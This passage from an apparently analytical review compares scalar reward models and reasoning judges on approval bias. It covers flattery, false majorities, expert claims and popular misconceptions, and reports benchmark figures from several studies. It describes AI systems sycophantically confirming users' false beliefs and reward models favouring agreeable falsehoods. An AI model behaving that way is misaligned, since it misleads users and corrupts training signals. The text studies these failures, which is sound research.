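Fein and colleagues also tested three of the scalar models, which rank in the same order as on JudgeBiasBench but have much higher rates. The rate rises from 10.5% to 23.7% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, from 13.7% to 30.8% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and from 19.8% to 58.3% for the Allen Institute's model. The most likely reason is that the two tests use different cues. JudgeBiasBench adds agreeable wording to an answer and leaves the user's message unchanged, while Fein and colleagues had the user state a false belief and offered the model an answer that confirmed it. A low sycophancy rate on JudgeBiasBench is therefore weak evidence that a judge won't favor answers that confirm a user's false belief.

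Comparing the published averages directly is also misleading, because they cover twelve biases for generative judges but only nine for scalar reward models. The scalar averages leave out position, bandwagon cues and words placed between the two answers. Kimi-K2-Instruct's published average (12.4%) is slightly worse than that of the two Skywork-Reward-V2 models (11.4%), but its average on the nine shared biases is better, at 9.1%.

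Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a scalar model with about 8 billion parameters, reaches a sycophancy rate similar to that of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion. It also does better than Qwen3-8B, the model it was built from, with a rate of 10.5% against 26.9% for Qwen3-8B as a generative judge. But the scalar version had an advantage in training, because it learned from a large body of preference data while Qwen3-8B was only prompted to judge.

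The filter probably favours the reasoning judges. It removed every pair in which a flattering rewrite fooled Gemini 2.5 Pro, itself a reasoning model, and those pairs are the most likely to fool similar models. The filter's effect also shows in the unaltered pairs. Claude agreed with the human label on 88.5% of them in the filtered sycophancy set but on only 74.0% in the unfiltered bandwagon set. The gap is about the same for DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, but only 8 points for Qwen3-8B. There are no such figures for scalar models, which were not tested on the bandwagon set.

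Some of the changed verdicts may have little to do with the cues. Over the nine biases, rewriting turned 288 of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B's correct verdicts wrong, all of which the bias sensitivity rate counts as bias, but it also turned 243 wrong verdicts right. The net loss is only 1.5 points of accuracy, and the difference between the two counts falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). For DeepSeek-R1, the counts over twelve biases are 444 and 222, a net loss of 4.9 points. The cue always makes the worse answer more attractive, so if it were the only cause, few verdicts should improve. More likely, rewording both answers moves close calls in either direction, and the filter kept rewrites in which the preferred answer was clearly better.

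Even a perfect score would not rule out approval bias in the HelpSteer3 labels, because those labels define which verdicts count as correct.

### Training both kinds of judge from one model

Zhou and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as both a generative judge and a scalar one on the same general preference dataset of 65,000 examples. They first trained the generative judge to imitate a small number of judgments with reasoning written by GPT-4o. They then trained it with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for matching the label and a penalty of 0.5 for breaking the required format. The standard scalar version used a hinge loss, which penalizes the model unless the preferred answer scores at least one point above the rejected one.

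They then repeated the training with what they call bias-aware data. For the style cues, GPT-4o wrote additional rejected answers that contained a subtle error and made much of a cue, such as flattery or an invented citation. The scalar judge learned from these through a contrastive loss, which compares the preferred answer $r^+$ with several rejected ones at once:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(r^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(r^+)/\tau} + \sum_i e^{s(r_i^-)/\tau}}$$

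Here $s$ is the score, and the sum runs over the original rejected answer and the ones GPT-4o added. The parameter $\tau$, set to 0.5, controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in score. With a single rejected answer and $\tau = 1$, this is the Bradley-Terry loss. With several rejected answers, the model can lower the loss only if it also scores the flattering wrong answers below the preferred one.

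| Judge trained from Qwen2.5-7B | Bias sensitivity rate | Accuracy without cues | Accuracy with cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative, ordinary data | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% |
| Scalar (hinge loss), ordinary data | 33.3% | 77.0% | 56.9% |
| Scalar (contrastive loss), ordinary data | 30.4% | 74.3% | 58.4% |
| Generative, bias-aware data | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% |
| Generative, bias-aware data, no teacher reasoning | 14.3% | 72.9% | 76.6% |
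| Scalar (contrastive loss), bias-aware data | 12.2% | 75.5% | 80.5% |

When trained on ordinary data, the generative judge was clearly less sensitive than the standard scalar judge, at 20.7% against 33.3%. The first figure again averages over twelve biases and the second over nine, but that can't explain the whole difference. Even if the three extra biases, which make up a third of its test pairs, had never swayed the generative judge, its rate on the other nine would be 31.0%. That is still below the standard scalar judge's 33.3%, though not below the contrastive one's 30.4%. The extra biases surely swayed it sometimes, so its rate on the other nine was lower than 31.0% and some advantage remains. This is the best evidence in the study that a reasoning judge can resist cues better than a scalar model when nothing in the training data warns against them.

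With bias-aware data the gap nearly closes, to 10.8% against 12.2%, and the difference in test sets could explain the rest. The generative judge was tested on three extra biases. If these overturned fewer than 8% of its correct verdicts, it did no better than the scalar judge on the nine biases they share. The proportions of bias-aware data also differed. The generative judge saw one bias-aware pair for every four ordinary ones, while the scalar judge saw one added answer for every original rejected answer. When the generative judge was also given equal numbers, its rate was 11.9%. A scalar judge trained in the same way from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 9.3%. Changing the data therefore lowered the rate much more than changing the type of judge, which is consistent with the earlier argument that the labels matter more than the format.

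The variant without teacher reasoning comes closest to isolating the effect of written reasons. It first learned to output only the verdict, then went through the same GRPO stage, and reached 14.3%. Judges that first imitated reasoning from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 10.8%, 12.1% and 14.1%. When Zhou and colleagues removed the penalty for breaking the format, the judge tended to skip its reasoning, and the rate rose from 10.8% to 13.6%. All of these differences favour reasoning, but they are small. The rate varied by a similar amount, for no obvious reason, when the share of bias-aware pairs changed. It was 10.8%, 15.1%, 11.1% and 11.9% with one, two, three and four bias-aware pairs for every four ordinary ones. Without repeated training runs, a three-point gain from reasoning is hard to distinguish from chance.

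Among judges trained from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, larger generative judges were less sensitive to the alterations than smaller ones, while scalar judges were about equally insensitive at every size. A small generative judge may therefore be more easily swayed than a scalar one.

Bias-aware training may have taught the judges to count flattery against an answer. All three judges trained on bias-aware data were more accurate with the cues than without them, the scalar one by five points. A judge that had only learned to ignore flattery would gain no accuracy from flattery added to the wrong answer. The filter may explain part of the gain, because it selected rewrites in which the preferred answer was still the better one. But the training data also put flattery only on rejected answers, so a judge could earn its reward by treating flattery as a sign of error, much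 as the scalar models of Li and colleagues did with "Yes, you are right." JudgeBiasBench would not reveal this, because it never puts flattery on the better answer.

The added answers may also contain mistakes, because GPT-4o both wrote them and checked that they were worse than the preferred answer. It discarded 11.9% of them. When the researchers repeated the check with a second model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, the two models agreed 83.7% of the time. That is not much more than the 79% expected by chance if both kept about 88% of the answers.

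### RM-Bench

Reasoning judges have opened a much wider lead on the benchmark RM-Bench. The judge chooses between two answers that differ in content in a small but important way, such as a wrong step in a calculation. Each answer has a short version, a longer one, and a longer one with formatting such as headings and bold type. The benchmark compares the versions in every combination, so in some pairs the flawed answer is longer and looks better. A judge needs to notice the error and resist the presentation to score well. People tend to like length and formatting, so the benchmark is relevant to approval bias, but it does not test whether judges resist flattery or a confident tone.

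*Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a reasoning reward model with 14 billion parameters that scores 85.9% on RM-Bench. The best scalar model in the comparison has 70 billion parameters and scores 70.9%. In its first turn, the reasoning model picks a few of nine possible criteria, such as factual accuracy or logical reasoning, and notes suspected problems in each answer. In its second, it rereads the answers with those problems in mind and gives a verdict. As with JudgeBiasBench, the judge skipped its reasoning when there was no penalty for a wrong format, and its scores fell. Accuracy was highest with two turns and declined with three and four.

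*Reward Reasoning Model*'s 32-billion-parameter judge also does well, scoring 84.0%, as does an 8-billion-parameter version of the two-turn model, which scores 85.0%. JudgeLRM, an earlier reasoning judge with 7 billion parameters, scores only 64.7%, less than a scalar model of the same size. The ranking changes on RewardBench, an older benchmark, where the 70-billion-parameter scalar model scores 95.1% and the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model scores 92.1%. Scalar models seem to fall behind on errors that take careful checking to find.

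The 15-point gap on RM-Bench is not a reliable measure of the current difference between the two kinds of judge, because Jiao and colleagues left out the Skywork-Reward-V2 models. These scalar models matched the reasoning judges on JudgeBiasBench, and one of them led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when Fein and colleagues tested it. The two models behind the gap also differ in more than reasoning. The 14-billion-parameter judge started from Qwen3, a newer model than the Llama 3.1 behind the scalar one, and part of its training data consisted of pairs of solutions to mathematics and programming problems, which is good preparation for finding small errors. It is also much slower, taking 15.9 seconds per verdict on the same two graphics processors, compared with a quarter of a second for the scalar model.

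Zhou and colleagues also ran their matched judges on RM-Bench, where the scalar judge scored 71.3% and the generative judge 59.3% after bias-aware training. But they gave the generative judge credit only if it chose the right answer in both orders, a rule that cannot lower a scalar model's score. The generative judge could have been right in one order on any of the remaining pairs, so its accuracy on single comparisons is between 59.3% and 79.7%, a range that includes the scalar judge's score.

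## The same model judging with and without reasoning

Scalar reward models and reasoning judges differ in so many ways that a gap between them is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning. Comparing a reasoning judge with a closely related model, or with itself when its reasoning is switched off, removes most of those differences, because both judges read the same prompt, give the same kind of verdict and share most of their knowledge. The choice of comparison can reverse the result. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang and colleagues told judges that 90% of people preferred the wrong answer. Across four preference datasets, DeepSeek-R1 lost between 13 and 36 points of accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, a closely related model that does not reason before answering, lost 19 to 45, while GPT-4o, which also does not reason first, lost only 4 to 11. Comparing R1 with GPT-4o would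 suggest that reasoning makes judges more susceptible to approval bias, whereas the closer comparison with V3 suggests the opposite.

Related models still differ in their training. DeepSeek made R1 and V3 from the same pretrained model, but R1 had extra reinforcement learning, much of it on mathematics and code, which may have changed its knowledge as well as its reasoning. The study's second pair is Llama 3.3 70B and a version of it that DeepSeek fine-tuned to imitate R1's reasoning. Any damage from that fine-tuning would look like an effect of reasoning. Switching reasoning on and off in one model avoids this problem, but developers often recommend different sampling settings for the two modes, and those settings affect how often a verdict changes by chance.

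### A false majority

Wang and colleagues took 100 pairs of answers from each of the four preference datasets, ran every judge three times at the same temperature and averaged the results. Their sample prompt limits the judge's reply to a single letter, so V3 and Llama gave verdicts without written reasons. The table shows accuracy before and after the false claim about the majority.

| Dataset | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | DeepSeek-V3 | Distilled Llama (reasoning) | Llama 3.3 70B |
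|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerton-DPO | 73% → 37% | 70% → 25% | 73% → 29% | 75% → 19% |
| Orca-DPO | 71% → 54% | 78% → 42% | 70% → 35% | 67% → 35% |
| Py-DPO | 74% → 58% | 75% → 45% | 65% → 53% | 85% → 55% |
| Truthy-DPO | 63% → 50% | 62% → 43% | 62% → 42% | 68% → 40% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to this cue, but their figures show the opposite within each family. R1 lost less than V3 on all four datasets, with an average loss of 20.5 points compared with 32.5. The distilled model lost less than Llama on three of the four. The nine-point difference between R1 and V3 on Emerton-DPO could be due to chance, since that dataset has only 100 pairs, but the average difference of 12 points over all 400 pairs is unlikely to be.

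R1 was still far from robust. Its accuracy and robustness rate on Emerton-DPO imply that the claim overturned about 51% of its correct verdicts, compared with 64% of V3's. The same calculation fails for Llama on two datasets. On Py-DPO, for example, Llama reportedly changed 23% of its verdicts but lost 30 points of accuracy. Accuracy can't fall by more than the share of verdicts that changed, so at least one of the published figures must be wrong.

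### A professor's word on factual questions

The study also used multiple-choice questions in mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology, each with ten options. This is closer to answering a question than to judging someone else's answer, but the correct option doesn't depend on what raters liked. A false majority had little effect on accuracy averaged over all five models, which fell by four points in mathematics, two in history and two in psychology, and did not change in chemistry. In mathematics, R1 made far fewer errors than V3 both with the cue (82% correct against 54%) and without it (92% against 56%), so its higher score with the cue is not evidence that it was less biased.

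A false statement from an expert did more damage. For one history question, the prompt attributed a wrong answer to a renowned Harvard professor.

| Subject | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | DeepSeek-V3 | Distilled Llama (reasoning) | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 94% → 91% | 60% → 33% | 57% → 38% | 41% → 29% |
| Chemistry | 91% → 78% | 51% → 20% | 40% → 38% | 40% → 20% |
| History | 69% → 52% | 67% → 49% | 61% → 29% | 69% → 52% |
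| Psychology | 82% → 70% | 78% → 66% | 71% → 45% | 76% → 70% |

R1 resisted the professor much better than V3 in mathematics and chemistry, but the two lost almost the same amount of accuracy in history and psychology. This may be because a judge can work out the answer to a calculation and check the professor's claim against it, while a history question depends mostly on what the judge remembers. But R1 also started far more accurate than V3 in mathematics and chemistry, and about equal in the other two subjects. So its resistance may come from knowing the right answer, however it got there, and the experiment can't separate this from a benefit of writing out reasons.

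The distilled model's results are only weak evidence that reasoning can make the bias worse. With the expert in the prompt, its accuracy fell by 32 points in history, against 17 for Llama, and by 26 in psychology, against 6. But its accuracy on the unaltered history questions was 61% in this experiment, 53% in a test with irrelevant sentences and 31% in a test of answer order. The 29% it scored with the expert in the prompt is only two points below the lowest of these. The DeepSeek pair is better evidence, because V3's accuracy without a cue was much steadier on the factual questions, and so was R1's except in chemistry.

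### What a warning recovers

Wang and colleagues then tried three remedies on the Truthy-DPO preference dataset and the chemistry questions. The first was a prompt that warned the judge about specific biases and told it, for example, to form its own view before considering others' opinions. The second told the judge to reflect on its reasoning and correct any bias it found, without naming specific biases. The third gave the judge five worked examples.

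| Judge and false claim | No claim | Claim | With specific warning | With self-reflection | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, majority, Truthy-DPO | 63% | 50% | 68% | 57% | 75% |
| V3, majority, Truthy-DPO | 62% | 43% | 72% | 43% | 73% |
| R1, expert, chemistry | 91% | 78% | 85% | 87% | 85% |
| V3, expert, chemistry | 51% | 20% | 24% | 34% | 43% |

On Truthy-DPO, the specific warning, a short paragraph in the prompt, helped V3 against a false majority more than additional training had helped R1, and V3 overtook R1. In chemistry, V3 stayed far below its original accuracy with every remedy, while telling R1 to reflect recovered nine of the 13 points it had lost. Averaged over all five judges, the specific warning gained up to 19 points, the examples up to 27 and self-reflection up to 16, depending on the cue and dataset.

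Several of these scores are higher than the judge's accuracy without the majority cue. The remedies may improve judging generally, but they may also teach the judge to reject the majority's answer. In the paper's worked example for this cue, 90% of students choose A and the correct answer is B. A judge could learn from such examples that the popular answer is wrong. Like JudgeBiasBench, the study put the cue only on wrong answers, so it could not detect this.

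Wang and colleagues also report that self-reflection works especially well for reasoning models, but their results provide little support for this. Against the expert in chemistry, Llama, a non-reasoning model, gained 28 points from self-reflection, more than any other judge, and the three non-reasoning models gained about as much on average as the two reasoning models.

### One small model, thinking on and off

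*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* compares Qwen3 models with thinking on and off. Its bias tests run the 4-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples from RewardBench. The paper reports the robustness rate, which it calls consistency. The right-hand columns cover Chat Hard, a subset of pairs that are hard to tell apart.

| Change | Thinking off, all | Thinking on, all | Thinking off, Chat Hard | Thinking on, Chat Hard |
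|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that 90% prefer one answer | 86.6% | 91.8% | 79.2% | 84.4% |
| Irrelevant sentence about one assistant | 89.2% | 93.8% | 84.1% | 89.1% |
| Named source, such as ChatGPT or a human expert | 91.2% | 93.2% | 85.7% | 83.7% |
| Worse answer made longer | 73.9% | 83.5% | 59.5% | 71.9% |

Thinking raised average consistency for every cue, although the figure for named sources fell by two points on Chat Hard. Much of the gain seems to come from steadier verdicts in general rather than from resistance to majorities. The irrelevant sentence in the second row describes an assistant's volunteer work at an animal shelter, so it can serve as a rough control for adding any sentence. Without thinking, the majority claim lowered consistency by 2.6 points more than the shelter sentence did, and with thinking by 2.0 points more. On Chat Hard, the extra loss was 4.9 points without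 thinking and 4.7 with it. The control is imperfect because the shelter sentence makes the assistant sound likeable, and differences this small could be chance.

The study doesn't report how often verdicts change when a prompt is repeated. The two modes also used different sampling settings. The temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next token, was 0.7 without thinking and 0.6 with it, but the model chose from a narrower set of likely tokens without thinking. These differences partly offset each other, so their combined effect on the comparison is unclear.

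A judge can also be consistent but wrong. One that always picks the flattering answer about the brain, whatever the prompt says about majorities, would score 100% for consistency and be wrong every time. Here, accuracy rose along with consistency, from 60.1% to 78.8% on Chat Hard and from 77.1% to 96.1% on reasoning tasks. Thinking used less than twice the computation. Adding seven worked examples to the non-thinking prompt used about eight times as much and gave less than half the average improvement.

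Small models are useful for this experiment because anyone can run the same weights in both modes, but they are a poor guide to how much a stronger judge would gain from reasoning. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below chance (50%) on Chat Hard both with and without thinking, so it apparently lacked the ability that thinking was supposed to bring out. A much stronger judge may already be steady without a long chain of thought, and so gain little from one.

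### Judges that cannot write

Typed decision models, which return a probability for each option and write no text, offer another comparison with a shared starting point. In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues tested eight of them alongside seven language-model judges, five from 2026. They counted a judge as biased in a test only if the cue, such as a claimed majority, clearly changed more than five verdicts in 100 beyond those that changed by chance. By this standard, a claimed majority biased five of the eight typed decision models and none of the five language-model judges from 2026.

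Two of the typed decision models, Perplexity Decider and Clef, start from Qwen3.8-27B, which was also one of the language-model judges. Under the majority claim, Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance as an ordinary judge, while Perplexity Decider changed 26 and Clef 27. Qwen3.8-27B ran with its hidden reasoning off, but the prompt required every language-model judge to write a short explanation before its verdict, so it still counts as a reasoning judge here. In one published reply to this prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 explains that a 90% majority doesn't measure accuracy, then picks the better answer.

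The missing explanation may account for some of this gap, but Lukassen and colleagues point out that fine-tuning and the form of the request also differ. The form seems to matter a lot for Clef. The majority claim raised the probability that Clef gave to the worse answer by 0.26 when the question, answers and claim came as one block of text, but by only 0.07 when each was in a separate labelled field. Clef wrote no explanation in either case. For Perplexity Decider, the same change in form made little difference (0.19 and 0.16).

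Explanations also didn't help with every cue. When the researchers rewrote answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, Qwen3.8-27B changed 35 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, and the two models derived from it changed 29 each. An emotional tone on the better answer cut the median accuracy of the 2026 language-model judges from 97% to 30%, and of the typed decision models from 99% to 42%. Some of the changed verdicts may be reasonable, because GPT-4-Turbo wrote the emotional versions and may also have made the answers less clear.

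### More reasoning in newer models

Many current models let developers choose a level of reasoning effort, so researchers should be able to test whether more reasoning reduces bias. Lukassen and colleagues didn't vary reasoning effort. They turned hidden reasoning off for the 2026 language-model judges, or set it to low effort where the provider required reasoning. Experiments from 2026 that do vary effort use other tasks or cues, so they are indirect evidence about approval bias.

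The effort setting is a poor measure of how much a model reasons. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort used no reasoning tokens on about 99% of more than 64,000 calls. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), Claude Opus 5 chose between two options and reasoned in none of 720 runs at medium effort, 3.3% at high effort and 21.8% at the maximum. Its overall split between the options stayed between 48% and 51% at all five effort levels. A researcher who compared only the settings might conclude that reasoning makes no difference, even though the model did not reason in most runs.

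More reasoning improves some models' judging more than others'. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro grade 200 proofs at its default setting and at high effort. High effort produced about four times as much reasoning and cost four times as much, but the model agreed with the reference grades 84% of the time at both settings. For GPT-OSS-120B, a smaller open model, agreement rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at the highest. This fits the idea that weaker judges have more to gain, though the study measured accuracy and added no misleading cues.

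*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) measured bias in 30 managerial decisions rather than in judging. Each decision came with and without an irrelevant feature, such as an arbitrary number or a different framing, and the bias score was how far the feature moved the model's choice along a fixed scale. Kraishan switched reasoning on and off in Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and compared DeepSeek-R1 and a reasoning version of Qwen3 with related non-reasoning models. Bias was slightly higher with reasoning in all four families, by 3.1% of the scale on average. The 95% interval runs from 1.0% lower to 7.4% higher, so reasoning is unlikely to reduce bias much on these tasks. However, Claude and GPT-5.1 rarely reasoned for long. GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120 reasoning tokens on average whether its limit was 1,024 or 8,192.

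A follow-up experiment in *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) is the one counterexample. An instruction to pursue profit shifted o4-mini's decisions by about 20 percentage points at low and default effort, but by only 3 at high effort. However, the experiment had only ten trials per condition, and three of its five models had already resisted the instruction in the main study. In Kraishan's experiment, simply telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering looked more promising than additional reasoning. It reduced the influence of an arbitrary number in all five decisions that contained one, although five cases were too few for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

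## Popular misconceptions and false premises

A judge can recognise flattery without any knowledge of the subject, but it has to recall the relevant fact to recognise the myth that people use only ten percent of their brains, because the claim reads like any true statement about the brain. Written reasoning helps less with recalling a fact than with checking a calculation.

Misconceptions are the hardest cues for a judge to resist, because the pretraining text, the annotators and the user may all favour the same false answer. When an answer is flattering but wrong, the judge's knowledge at least counteracts the raters' preference for it. A judge that has learned the false answer may use its chain of thought only to argue for it.

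### Three causes of the same wrong verdict

A judge may prefer the myth because it lacks information showing that the myth is false, in which case a reference answer would help. It may have that information but favor answers that agree with the user, who believes the myth, and then hiding the user's belief would help. Or it may have the information but favor the answer it predicts a rater would like better, which is what training on preference labels rewards. In that case, it needs different labels or clearer instructions.

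Researchers can tell these causes apart by giving the same judge three tasks. First, they ask it how much of the brain people use. Then they have it grade a true and a false answer to that neutral question. Finally, they have it grade the same two answers after the user has said that people use ten percent.

| Question alone | Grading, neutral question | Grading, user's belief shown | Likely cause |
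|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Does not know |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Defers to the user |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Predicts what raters like |

The last pattern could also occur because the judge came to believe the myth while grading, since it reads an argument for the myth then but not when it answers the question on its own. Telling the judge to consider only truth should change its verdict if it was predicting what raters would say, but not if it now believes the myth.

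A scalar reward model can't answer a question in words, so the closest way to test what it knows is to have it score answers without the user's suggestion. Fein and colleagues did this, keeping only the questions a model got right before they added the suggestion. But if a scalar model scores a myth above the correct answer even without the suggestion, it may not know the correct answer or it may have learned the raters' preferences, and the scores can't show which.

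The evidence for deference comes mostly from models that answer questions rather than grade answers. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) chose 15 famous poems that five AI assistants could all attribute correctly. They wrote 300 prompts in which a user credited a poem to the wrong poet and asked for an analysis. The assistants frequently repeated the wrong name without correcting it. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) also found that models that rejected plainly wrong sums accepted the same sums once the user claimed to agree with them.

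Reasoning doesn't reliably prevent sycophancy. Feng, Chen and Ma (2026) found in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* that reasoning generally makes final decisions less sycophantic, though models remained more vulnerable when the pressure came from an authority. The user's belief can also change the reasoning itself. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and Siauw (2026) had users assert wrong answers to questions about images. Restoring the models' own correct reasoning corrected 79.2% of the sycophantic answers on tasks that needed a lot of reasoning. These models could reach the right answer, but the user's claim had misdirected their reasoning.

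### A preference model and 266 misconceptions

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic also ran the experiment that much of the later work on misconceptions builds on. To study the human labels, they first had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic preference dataset using 23 features, such as whether one answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A regression on these features predicted the human choice 71.3% of the time, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points.

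For the main test, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions. About half came from a podcast about health fads and from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular falsehoods. The researchers generated the rest with GPT-4. They sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty by asking Claude 2 how likely each one was to be true, so the hardest were the ones it rated most likely.

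In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The scalar preference model used in training Claude 2 scored three kinds of reply: a short correction written by a person, a longer correction that explained the mistake, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. It scored the agreeing reply above the short correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the longer correction above the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply scored higher 45% of the time.

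The 95% figure is weaker evidence about misconceptions than it seems. The researchers picked each agreeing reply from 4,096 attempts because another preference model scored it highest, while they deliberately kept the short correction bare. Much of the gap may therefore come from detail and polish. The 45% figure is fairer because the longer corrections came from the same language model as the agreeing replies, although those corrections did not go through the same selection. Agreeing replies did best where Claude 2 was least sure of the facts, which suggests that the preference model's lack of knowledge played a part, provided the two models were unsure of the same things.

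Human raters also became less reliable as difficulty rose. Five crowd workers without internet access compared each reply that agreed with a misconception to the longer correction. They usually preferred the correction, but less often on harder misconceptions. None of them had written the prompt, so the agreeing reply didn't confirm their own beliefs unless they happened to share the misconception. Raters can therefore prefer a persuasive falsehood even when they have no desire to be flattered.

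The researchers then used the preference model for best-of-N sampling, which generates many replies and keeps the one with the highest score. They instructed a language model to agree with users and sampled 4,096 replies to each misconception. For comparison, they also selected replies with an oracle that always preferred a truthful one. On the hardest misconceptions, the selected reply was sycophantic about 75% of the time with the preference model and about 25% with the oracle. Since the oracle would have selected a truthful reply if there was one, about a quarter of these misconceptions apparently had none among their 4,096 replies. In the other three quarters, a truthful reply was available, but the preference model selected a sycophantic one about two times in three.

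Averaged over all the misconceptions, choosing by the preference model still reduced sycophancy. It reduced sycophancy more when the researchers began the conversation with an added exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. Even a scalar model can receive an instruction this way. The exchange contained no facts about the misconceptions, so the improvement suggests that part of the failure came from the model not fully using information it had about which replies were true. The exchange might also have made the model score any agreement lower, including agreement with users who are right, but the test couldn't show this because every user in it was wrong.

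Newer scalar models have not solved the problem. The three that Shapira and colleagues tested often gave higher scores to answers that agreed with a false belief, including on questions from TruthfulQA. They did so slightly more often when the user challenged a previous answer than when the user suggested a wrong one. Their theory also explains why a biased judge can do so much damage on questions about misconceptions. The formula for the increase in agreeing answers contains the factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the user. This factor is largest when the model agrees half the time. In the earlier example, agreement rose from 50% to 55% at $\beta = 1$. With the same reward gap, agreement in a model that starts at 2% rises only to 2.4%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that confident knowledge effectively removes the amplification. That holds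 for weak optimization, but at $\beta = 10$ the second model would go from 2% to 13%.

### Problems with a false premise

Mathematics can test deference without relying on memory, because a model can find a false premise by working through the problem. *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 study, introduced two benchmarks. In one, models grade solutions to mathematics problems, with images as well as text. In the other, they receive "fake tasks", problems whose conditions contradict each other. The fake tasks build on iGSM, a program that can generate as many school-style word problems as researchers need by defining quantities in terms of one another. If a problem's conditions were that Ann has three more apples than Ben and Ben has two more than Ann, a model that calculated how many apples Ann has would have accepted a premise that can't be true.

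GPT 5.2, set to high reasoning effort, behaved sycophantically on 36.03% of the synthetic fake tasks. The rate was 70.24% "excluding the samples where the model was not competent enough". For both figures to hold, the study must have excluded at least about 49% of the samples (1 − 0.3603 / 0.7024). The exclusion is meant to separate deference from ignorance, much like the first step of the three-step test. The 70.24% rate therefore applies only to the samples that remained, not to contradictory problems in general, and a different standard of competence could change it a great deal.

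These figures also describe a model solving problems, not judging answers. They show that a model can defer often even at high reasoning effort, but they don't measure how often a reasoning judge does. The study's finding about training is more closely related to approval bias. Applying SimPO, which trains a model directly on preference pairs, increased the number of sycophantic failures.

There is also a dispute about whether contradictory problems measure sycophancy. *BrokenMath* (2025), an earlier benchmark, criticises tests that use ambiguous or contradictory questions because such questions are badly posed. A model might treat a contradiction as a typing error and solve the problem the user seems to have meant, which would be helpful rather than deferential. *BrokenMath* instead asks models to prove false theorems that are well posed. According to the announcement of INSAIT's *BrokenMath*,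 experts verified all 504 of them. A model that "proves" a false theorem is plainly wrong, so this design would also suit a test of judges better than contradictory problems would.

### Recalling facts and working them out

If reasoning helps mainly with what a judge can derive, reasoning judges should beat scalar models clearly on logic and code but only slightly on factual questions. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) allows a rough check. In each of its 350 pairs, GPT-4o gave one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question. The two answers differ little in style because the same model wrote both. Correctness depends on an answer key or a program's tests, not on human preferences. The knowledge questions come from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult college-level exam questions.

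| Judge | Type | Knowledge | Reasoning | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning model | 67.5% | 89.8% | 100.0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning model | 63.0% | 69.4% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning model | 59.1% | 82.7% | 92.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prompted to reason | 62.3% | 66.3% | 64.3% |
| GRM-Gemma-2B | Scalar | 63.0% | 53.1% | 54.8% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | Scalar | 62.3% | 69.4% | 50.0% |
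| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 59.7% | 66.3% | 50.0% |

The results fit the prediction well. A two-billion-parameter scalar model did as well as o3-mini at low effort on knowledge but far worse on reasoning and coding. Raising o3-mini's effort from low to high added 20 points on reasoning but only 4.5 on knowledge. The knowledge gain amounts to seven more correct verdicts out of 154 pairs, which could be chance.

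However, as in the RM-Bench comparison by Zhou and colleagues, the scoring disadvantages the generative judges, because they got no credit if their verdict changed with the order of the answers. Inconsistent verdicts may therefore hide some of their knowledge. Written reasoning may help with that too. GPT-4o judged 44.2% of the knowledge pairs correctly when it gave only a verdict and 50.6% when it first wrote its own answer and compared the two responses.

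Tan and colleagues also had four models answer the questions themselves, which resembles the first step of the three-step test. On knowledge questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 61.0% correctly and judged 62.3% correctly, and GPT-4o's two rates were also close. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered only 33.1% correctly but judged 49.4% correctly. The close match for the first two models suggests that a judge's knowledge limits how accurately it judges, but these overall rates don't show whether a judge went wrong on the same questions it couldn't answer.

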